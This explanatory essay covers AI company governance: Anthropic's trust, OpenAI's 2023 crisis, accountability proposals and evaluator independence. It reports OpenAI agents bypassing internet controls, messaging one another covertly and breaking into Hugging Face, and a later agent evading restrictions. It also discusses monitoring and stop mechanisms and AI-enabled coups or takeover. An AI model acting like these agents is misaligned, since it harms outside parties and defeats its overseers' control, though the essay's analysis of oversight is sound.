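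If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for its 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. They would have to persuade a majority of the board. On a full board, that would take the directors in all four of the Trust's seats, unless a director from the founders' side joined them. If the other founders and the employees supported Amodei, they could then overrule the Trust. Anthropic's rules allow for roughly what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when OpenAI had no such rules. The Trust can therefore restrain a chief executive much more easily if he has lost his colleagues' support.

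### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On paper, the board was protecting the company's mission as it was designed to do. Its directors had no duty to increase profits and did not need to ask investors. Microsoft had put in $10 billion that January, but it had no vote and could not stop them.

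Others had no vote but could withhold what OpenAI needed. Many employees held equity that would be worth very little if the company, valued at more than $80 billion, fell apart. Microsoft supplied the computing power and offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. If they had gone, the directors would have kept full legal control of an organisation with almost nobody in it, while a similar one started up inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say.

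Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. All but one of the original directors left the board.

The board's legal power had some value even then. Altman agreed to return without his board seat and to accept an investigation, and he would hardly have accepted either condition if the directors had been powerless. He regained the seat the following March, after the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation. WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. But Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed their safety mission required it.

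Whatever their motives, the directors never showed staff a specific danger. Employees had to weigh a vague complaint about candour against their savings, jobs and a leader most of them liked. If the board had shown them evidence that a model was about to cause serious harm, more might have stayed. So the episode is good evidence that a board can't dismiss a popular chief executive without explaining why, but weaker evidence about what would happen in an open dispute over safety.

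Worried investors and customers asked Anthropic that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could, although she expected the structure to make the company more stable. The Trust chose only one of Anthropic's five directors at the time, so Israel's answer was easier to defend in 2023 than it would be now.

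Anthropic's suppliers also own much more of the company than they used to. Zinner reported that Amazon has 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, none of it with general voting rights. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the IPO. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Suppliers' contracts also set the terms on which Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent.

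There is no evidence that any of them has used these rights to influence the company. Anthropic also has more money than OpenAI had in 2023. It expected to keep around $117 billion from its share sales, on top of its existing cash, and about $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. A supplier could not easily leave it short of money. But it also needs chips to train models, and nobody else could quickly replace those that a large supplier provides.

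### The case that guardians do too little

Before OpenAI's crisis, the economists Hart and Zingales had a theory of this kind of pressure. They described an "amoral drift", in which companies with public shareholders tend to lose their social commitments over time, and attributed it to takeovers. Suppose a carefully run company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to run it recklessly offers $110. A shareholder who dislikes recklessness might refuse if the decision were hers alone, but she owns one share in a billion and her choice will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she takes the extra $10. Other shareholders reason in the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this may become reckless first, to push up the share price and keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

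Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist pressure to put profit first by writing limits into the company's charter, keeping shares with extra votes, or creating a board like that of a charitable foundation. All three take power away from ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic followed this approach, but that the real threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. AI companies depend unusually heavily on them because top researchers and companies with enough computing power are scarce. Founders or directors who are protected from shareholders' votes can still be forced to give in if employees threaten to resign or suppliers threaten to cut off supplies.

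Anthropic's new structure supports part of this argument. A hostile bidder has no realistic way to take control while the founders hold their special share. A takeover is therefore no longer the main danger to the mission, and staff and suppliers matter more. Class E shares partly address the problem with staff. The employees with the most votes will be those who have promised the most stock to charity, and so have less to gain personally from a higher share price. But their charities still gain from a higher price, and the shares do nothing about employees who leave.

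The theory also assumes that employees with equity will press for profit, but some have done the opposite. Jan Leike, a safety leader at OpenAI, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. But researchers who leave in protest may make drift worse, because the people who remain are more likely to accept the company's direction.

The record since 2023 mostly fits the prediction of drift. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns, and both OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their promises to pause. Google DeepMind and Meta, which have no mission guardian, weakened theirs too. If guardians had made a large difference, the companies that have them should have kept their promises better. The best counterexamples are Anthropic's delay in November and its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, but the company's leaders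 announced those decisions. Neither the Trust nor the Foundation is known to have forced a costly safety decision on unwilling managers.

### The case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but are themselves worried that guardians may do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentives to keep them on course. Guardians might then both hurt investors and set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

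The consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave control of the Ben & Jerry's board to independent directors, who would choose their own successors. They could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

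In July 2021 the directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever went to court against each other. An activist investor, one who buys shares to push for changes, became involved, and Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

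The directors did not get what they wanted either. They had said that selling the ice cream there was against the company's social mission, but in 2022, before the licence expired, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling it permanently. Unilever moved its ice-cream businesses into a separate company in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, and Altman ended up back in charge. Some of the researchers who cared most about safety later left to found ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

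The paper contrasts these two companies with the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both have outside investors, but bodies with a charitable mission control them. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation funds scientific research, among other things. When the companies earn more, the school and the researchers can receive more, so the controlling body and the investors want much the same thing. At Ben & Jerry's, in contrast, the directors thought some profitable sales were wrong in themselves.

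OpenAI combines elements of both arrangements. Its Foundation, like Hershey's trust, has more to give away when the company does well. But the Foundation's mission also covers the dangers of OpenAI's products, and there profit and mission can conflict sharply. Since the Foundation could sell its 26% and still choose the directors, it could one day have complete control and no financial interest in profit. Anthropic's trustees already have no such interest, though they have much less control.

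### How much two failures prove

Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could override investors and had a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both companies had a public crisis. They conclude that such guardians are risky for investors and predict that few companies will choose them in future, but they do not claim that such guardians will always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

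Two crises at two companies are alarming, but too few to show how often crises happen. If each arrangement had only a one-in-three chance of ending in a crisis, both would still do so one time in nine. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians under Unilever for about 25 years, and OpenAI has combined a controlling nonprofit with outside investors for about seven. Two crises in those 32 years is one every 16 years on average, a risk an investor might reasonably accept if the guardians did some good in between.

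When guardians quietly persuade managers to drop a bad idea, they leave no public record, so their success is harder to see than a lawsuit. Ben & Jerry's directors, for example, may have won many private arguments with Unilever before 2021.

The losses at Unilever also had other causes, so it is hard to say how much of the damage over the whole period came from the ice cream. In January 2022 the company failed in an unpopular attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business for £50 billion, and its shares fell sharply.

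A deeper problem with saying that these guardians did too much is that they set back their missions because they lost. Unilever found a way around the decision of Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to reverse its own. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had fully controlled the Israeli licence, they would still have hurt Unilever, but they would have stopped the sales. The two cases therefore support the narrower warning that a guardian who takes a drastic step without the power to see it through can leave the mission worse off. Believers in amoral drift could agree, since they also think that guardians are weaker than they look.

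OpenAI's case may not be a clear setback for its mission. The researchers who left might build safer systems elsewhere, or they might only add another competitor to the race. Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger, so the evidence doesn't show that the result was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

The paper is more convincing about what guardians need, which is the ability to explain a decision to the people whose cooperation it requires, and milder measures than dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss theirs, but after they used it they had little left to negotiate except the terms of backing down.

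### What Anthropic's later filing changes

Five months before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fried and Reiter classed its trustees as "partly insulated" because investors could dismiss them. They thought this might explain why the company had avoided a crisis like OpenAI's, but also noted that trustees who fear dismissal are more likely to do too little.

That classification no longer fits well. Outside investors now need the founders' support to win any general vote, so the Trust is better protected from investors than the paper assumed. But the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, so it is poorly protected from the people it is supposed to watch. Fried and Reiter's categories measure only how well guardians are protected from investors, which made sense when investors had the power to overrule them.

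The new arrangement makes a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely. The founders have billions of dollars in the company and would lose money along with other shareholders if trustees ruined it with a reckless gesture, and they can restrain trustees who try. But the arrangement also makes it more likely that the company will do something profitable that endangers other people, because the Trust can do little if founders and staff agree on it. thezvi describes the Trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and expects it to run the company only after enough founders have left.

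Anthropic's share sale also counts against the prediction that such structures will stay rare, at least for companies that investors badly want to own. Buyers paid nearly $120 billion across the public and private sales for shares that did not let them outvote the founders or choose most of the board. One sale in a year of great enthusiasm for AI is not conclusive, and a weaker company might have had to offer investors more control.

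### What an outsider can learn from structure

xAI and Google DeepMind show what is missing when a company has no guardian. Musk's majority at SpaceX, which owns xAI, lets him put safety ahead of profit or ignore it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have similar freedom at Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

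Neither company has to choose profit every time, and a founder with a majority of the votes can be more generous than any trustee. But to predict what these companies will do, an outsider has to predict what one or two people will want, and has no reason to expect the same from whoever controls those votes next.

One useful measure is how many people would have to change their minds for a careful company to become careless. At SpaceX the number is one, and at Alphabet it is two. At Anthropic, four founders could redirect the special share, but the Trust's directors would stay on the board unless employees helped to overrule the Trust. At OpenAI it would take most of the Foundation's board. A sudden change is less likely when more people have to agree to it, but the number is a weaker guide when the same people sit on both boards or when they all depend on the same chief executive for information.

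Having many guardians can also make a reckless company harder to correct, because many people may need to agree before it changes course, and they may be slow. Outsiders also can't tell from ownership documents whether a trustee would risk a fight with 5,000 employees. The OpenAI board looked stronger on paper in early November 2023 than it turned out to be three weeks later. If the Trust or the Foundation published its disagreements with management, even a year late and with the commercial details removed, outsiders could begin to judge whether it ever uses its power.

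## Accountability for decisions

If Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation published their disagreements with management, outsiders would know more but could still do nothing about a decision they disliked. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence, such as dismissal, a fine or an order to reverse it. People often confuse it with three other things:

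- Transparency means letting outsiders see what happened.
- Responsibility means having made the decision, or having had the job of making it.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty.

Suppose a manager releases a model despite a tester's warning, and the model leaks a hospital's records. The manager is responsible. The company is transparent if it publishes the warning, and liable if a court can make it pay the hospital. The manager is accountable only if somebody, perhaps the board, can demand an explanation and dismiss him for a bad one. The company could settle with the hospital without anyone having to explain the decision. Accountability can also exist in secret, as when a spy agency answers to a committee of legislators that meets in private.

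A company can publish a great deal about its decisions without being accountable to anyone for them. For example, a developer whose founder holds most of the votes might publish 300 pages of test results before a release, including the finding that one in 50 attempts to get help with a weapon succeeds, and the founder's reasons for going ahead anyway. Readers can object, but they can't do anything about the decision if the board cannot remove the founder, no law forbids the release, and customers like the product. The results are still worth publishing, because a legislator might use them later to write a law.

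### Three questions about who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who answers for approving it?
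2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer must name a person with the authority to decide, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a way to halt work that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its way to halt work may say so instead. Anything less counts as no answer, including "We have a rigorous safety process", which meets none of these requirements. A company would pass if it could say that since 1 March a named executive has been able to halt any training run, that she has reviewed 40 decisions and changed six after a challenge, and that outsiders watched her stop a run in a drill.

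The paper's three measures would produce such answers. One is a record of each important decision, written before anyone acts on it. It lists who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether it could still be undone. Someone later adds the outcome. The public sees a summary with the decision-maker's name, while the challengers' names stay confidential so that junior staff can object safely. British finance already has something similar. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that senior managers there answer for how their part of the business uses AI.

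Another measure is a supervisor inside each developer, with an employee's access and money from a pooled fund, so that no company pays its own supervisor. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size or letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.)

The last measure is a pair of published times, one for how long a model took to build and one for how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and the checkers need 80 days for each. They start on the second model 20 days late and the third 40 days late, and by the time they start on the fourth, the fifth is ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They do not claim that a fast check is a good one. They also want each developer to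 say in advance what checks it must finish before its next big step.

A developer could start publishing its records and deadlines immediately without anyone else's agreement, but the supervisor needs a contract to have the power to stop work, and a law for that power to last.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and the cost of going first

Naming one person makes it easy for a company to blame that person alone for a failure that many people caused. Whoever signs off a release relies on tests that other people designed months earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record everyone's part and judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not whether it turned out well. They concede that this only reduces the problem. People with too much to lose choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Some extra caution might be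 welcome at an AI developer, but managers might also avoid ordering a test if they would have to answer for its result.

Complying only on paper is probably the more likely failure. A company could add an objection to the record after the decision, or set the supervisor's triggers so high that they never apply. The paper predicts that much of what developers publish will sound plausible but be impossible to check. Requiring a tested stop helps because a drill is harder to fake than a policy document. However, a company could still choose an easy drill.

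Going first should put a developer at less of a disadvantage than pausing would, because it would reveal who makes decisions, not how the developer's models work. But the paper's estimate of this disadvantage is a little optimistic. An injured person's lawyer would look for a signed record of an overridden warning, so a rival that kept no records would be safer in court. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that hospitals and banks will prefer a supplier whose decisions they can defend, but admit that this depends on customers asking for it. They would delay the binding stops until enough developers had signed up.

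Nobody has tried the whole scheme at an AI developer. The case for it rests on organisational theory and on fifty older arrangements, from football referees to quarantine, some of which failed badly. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The measures are unproven, but the questions are still useful because anyone can ask them about something that has already happened.

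### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Its agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but those of the break-in come from Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, as cited by CTech.

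| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it repairs the affected service and resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
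| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish their own |

OpenAI's staff had a warning about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had built a way to communicate, or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

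Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, and the FBI knew about it, well before OpenAI realised its own agents were behind it, according to *Reuters* (Paganini, 2026), a summary of the news agency's reporting. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

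OpenAI's staff could stop the tests and began doing so on 19 July, but it is less clear who had the authority to stop them earlier. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were vague. Its account doesn't name anyone who approved the restart in July. People had decided to run the tests with weaker safeguards than customers get and without the monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere, so its description of the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed" is true only of the individual steps. An essay on AIhub argues that blaming a system's "autonomous behavior" seems to explain a failure while hiding the human choices behind it.

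OpenAI announced its involvement a day after making the connection. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The report came about a month later. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published its findings as they came in and corrected them publicly until the end of July.

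Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Those dates exclude the warning in late May and the following week, when agents gained full control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The investigators were there to study the agents' behaviour, not the managers' decisions. The public has only OpenAI's own account of why the May warning went no further, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the matter.

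### Two pauses and a slow stop

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a separate reason. An unreleased model called Astra, which had no part in the break-in, seemed to be reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pausing at that level, so a written promise may have worked as intended. But the company was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted, so future models may face a different rule.

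OpenAI also set deadlines. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that when OpenAI replayed the July events with the new system running, the system alerted staff more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face.

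On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They ended it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, they missed the deadline for those by about two hours. OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice a problem from weeks to minutes, but it was still slow to decide what to do.

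OpenAI then abandoned the model involved and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm that the gap was closed and test its security further. OpenAI's November paper *Managing frontier AI risk* adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The company also built a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, as OpenAI's *Control Room* explains. The faster switch should fix the mechanical part of September's failure, but it is little use if the person operating it doesn't know whether to stop the model.

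OpenAI can now meet most of the standard in *Who Can Say No?*. It has dates, numbers and a stop it has used. It is not known to have named the person who can order or refuse a stop, and nobody outside the company can order one. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

### Staff who object

The late-May warning came from OpenAI's own staff, and insiders will often be the first to see a danger. They need to be able to reach someone who can act and keep their jobs afterwards.

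Safety staff usually advise executives, who make the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Executives can reasonably have the power to override advisers, since somebody has to decide and advisers can be wrong, but it is dangerous if nobody reviews the overrides. If executives had to send the committee written reasons for each override, and the committee published how often overrides happened, outsiders could tell whether the advice affected decisions.

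A company can also change who gives the advice. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Contracts can stop people from criticising an organisation even after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he gave up his equity so that he could speak freely. OpenAI dropped the term that May after journalists exposed it. The next month, current and former staff published an open letter complaining that whistleblowers lacked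 protection, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime, so they do little for someone who reports a dangerous but legal decision. Company policies can go further. In its safety policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and promised not to use contract terms to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But such a policy protects people from retaliation only if someone independent can decide whether retaliation has occurred.

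Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had told them the reason was their dealings with outside safety groups, and Balesni denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email, using access that Wang had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

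Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had done wrong. Even if the dismissals were fair, colleagues who don't know which conversation broke the rules may decide to avoid outside investigators altogether. A reviewer from outside management who could see the evidence, and reinstate people if it was weak, would protect both the company's secrets and its critics.

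### Evaluators inside the company

On 16 November, two months after Altman had followed Dario Amodei in promising outside evaluators access like an employee's, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
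| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators, but points out that this is nothing like an employee's access. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which matters most for accountability. An evaluator with that job could have asked in September why a 30-minute rule took two and a half hours.

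OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from that promise. OpenAI has not yet kept it, but has not clearly broken it either, because it calls the agreements a first phase and plans a broader project with Transluce in early 2027.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data about how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic had a serious reason to cut much of this evidence from the published version, since revealing methods for speeding up progress could worsen the race to build advanced AI. But without the evidence, readers can't judge whether METR's estimate that the pace roughly doubled is too high or too low. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full version and publish only whether it agreed with the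 estimate, which would test the conclusion without revealing the methods.

### What makes an evaluator independent

The obvious test of a reviewer's independence is whether it has financial ties to the organisation it reviews. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts until both firms collapsed.

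An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for all its information. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need to run every model involved, read complete records of what the models did, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI decides how much of this to allow and can decline to invite an evaluator back. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has since signed a new agreement with METR, but for a narrower study than METR wanted.

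Control over publication matters as much as access. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. These terms are decent for reporting on a model but weaker for reporting on managers, because the best evidence about a manager's decision may be what a colleague said in private.

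NASA has a separate team check software whose failure could kill astronauts, and gives that team its own managers and budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this that independence must be technical, managerial and financial. They also want AI supervisors to have powers like those of bank supervisors, who can order a bank to change course and ultimately close it. Even such powers may not be enough. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

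Independent evaluators are also hard to find, because few people have the skill to examine a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or may want to. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it, even if someone else pays their salary now. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have supervised. This would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the work less attractive to the few people who can do it.

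## Who would hold power over the systems, and by what right?

Even with unlimited time and access, evaluators testing a model could not learn what its owner will ask it to do. They might find the model perfectly safe, in that it never helps criminals, never escapes from a test and always obeys its owner. A company could pass every safety test, make an honest profit, and still leave three or four people in command of a system that nobody else could resist.

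*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. AI that outperforms human experts and can run weapons and robots would remove that need. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would not remove the danger, because a developer could align the system to one person.

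Trying to seize power this way could also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI completely, since he couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power for itself.

### Legitimacy as a criterion

Power is legitimate if its holder has a right to it that the people under it have good reason to accept. The case for judging AI developers by legitimacy runs as follows:

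1. Whoever controls the most capable AI may gain great power over people who neither own it nor use it.
2. AI may also replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has limited such power in the past.
3. Power over people needs a justification, and being good at building AI is not one.
4. Profit and safety do not supply the justification.
5. So people should also ask by what right a developer's leaders would hold this power, and who could take it away.

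No company has such power yet, so a sceptic could reject the first premise. Forethought was writing about capabilities far beyond those of April 2025. But hacking is one of them, and in August 2026 OpenAI's Astra already seemed close to the company's "Critical" level for it. Rules also have to be in place before anyone has such power, because a leader who already has it can ignore them.

A better objection is that if several competing developers have similar systems, none can dominate the others. This holds only while their systems stay similar, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might pull ahead. Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several.

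The third premise looks too demanding if it applies to every business. A supermarket chain has power over what a town eats, and nobody asks for a vote on it, but shoppers can go elsewhere and the council can regulate the shop. An organisation needs a stronger justification for its power as it becomes harder to avoid or regulate. A company selling a writing assistant therefore needs little more than the law's permission, while one whose system could disable a country's defences needs far more.

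The public would find out whether a founder was wise only after he had power, when it might be too late to remove him. This counts against the argument that a wise founder who cured cancer would need no further justification.

### Consent, law and results

A right to hold power could come from the consent of the people it affects, from lawful authority, or from good results. Companies, states and coalitions of states have different strengths:

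| Who controls the AI | Consent of those affected | Lawful authority | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Customers, staff and investors choose to deal with it; other people don't | It owns its systems, under property law that nobody wrote with such power in mind | It has the expertise, but rivals push it to hurry |
| A democratic state | Voters can remove the government; foreigners can't | Strong, as long as courts and legislators can restrain the leader | It can stop a race at home, but has an army and police to misuse the AI with |
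| A coalition of democracies | Several electorates have a say; most of the world has none | A treaty, which works only if the strongest member obeys it | Members can check one another, but may be slow |

A state has the best claim to authority over its own citizens, but its claim is much weaker over a farmer in Kenya whose livelihood depends on decisions made in Washington. A company's claim rests mostly on results, which are the hardest basis for authority to check in advance. Lawful authority is the easiest to check, but it isn't enough by itself, since an authoritarian government can write laws that permit whatever it wants.

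### Hidden loyalties and leaders' own access

The 2025 Forethought report proposes steps developers can take to address these worries, such as ensuring that their models have no hidden loyalty to company leaders. Once AI does most of a company's research, a chief executive could order it, without any other person knowing, to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on, until an army bought a model that was loyal to him.

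Independent auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. The company could also split development between teams, have several people review all the code, and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that later tampering could be detected. Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Nobody has announced a similar search for models that secretly work for a developer's executives, who have little reason to commission one.

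Leaders' own use of the systems also needs limits. Developers often have versions of a model without the usual safeguards, and an executive could demand access to one. Forethought wants security measures that apply even to the most senior insiders, such as requiring several people's permission and logging every use. Shareholder votes and mission guardians do little to limit this, because they affect who becomes chief executive, not how that person uses the model.

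There should be more than one centre of control. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several developers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Giving everyone access to every AI capability would prevent a monopoly but would also arm terrorists, so Forethought recommends sharing AI's strategic skills widely, giving its hacking abilities first to people defending important systems, and restricting its use in weapons design, with oversight by several government bodies.

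A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that many would-be plotters are opportunists who will act only if they see an opening, and that some protections can't be removed without other people's agreement. This is plausible, but Forethought's report relies on scenarios because nobody has attempted such a coup. The rules are also hard to write. A military robot trained to obey both the law and the president needs a rule for which comes first when they conflict, and an official in a hurry might leave that out.

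### An international project

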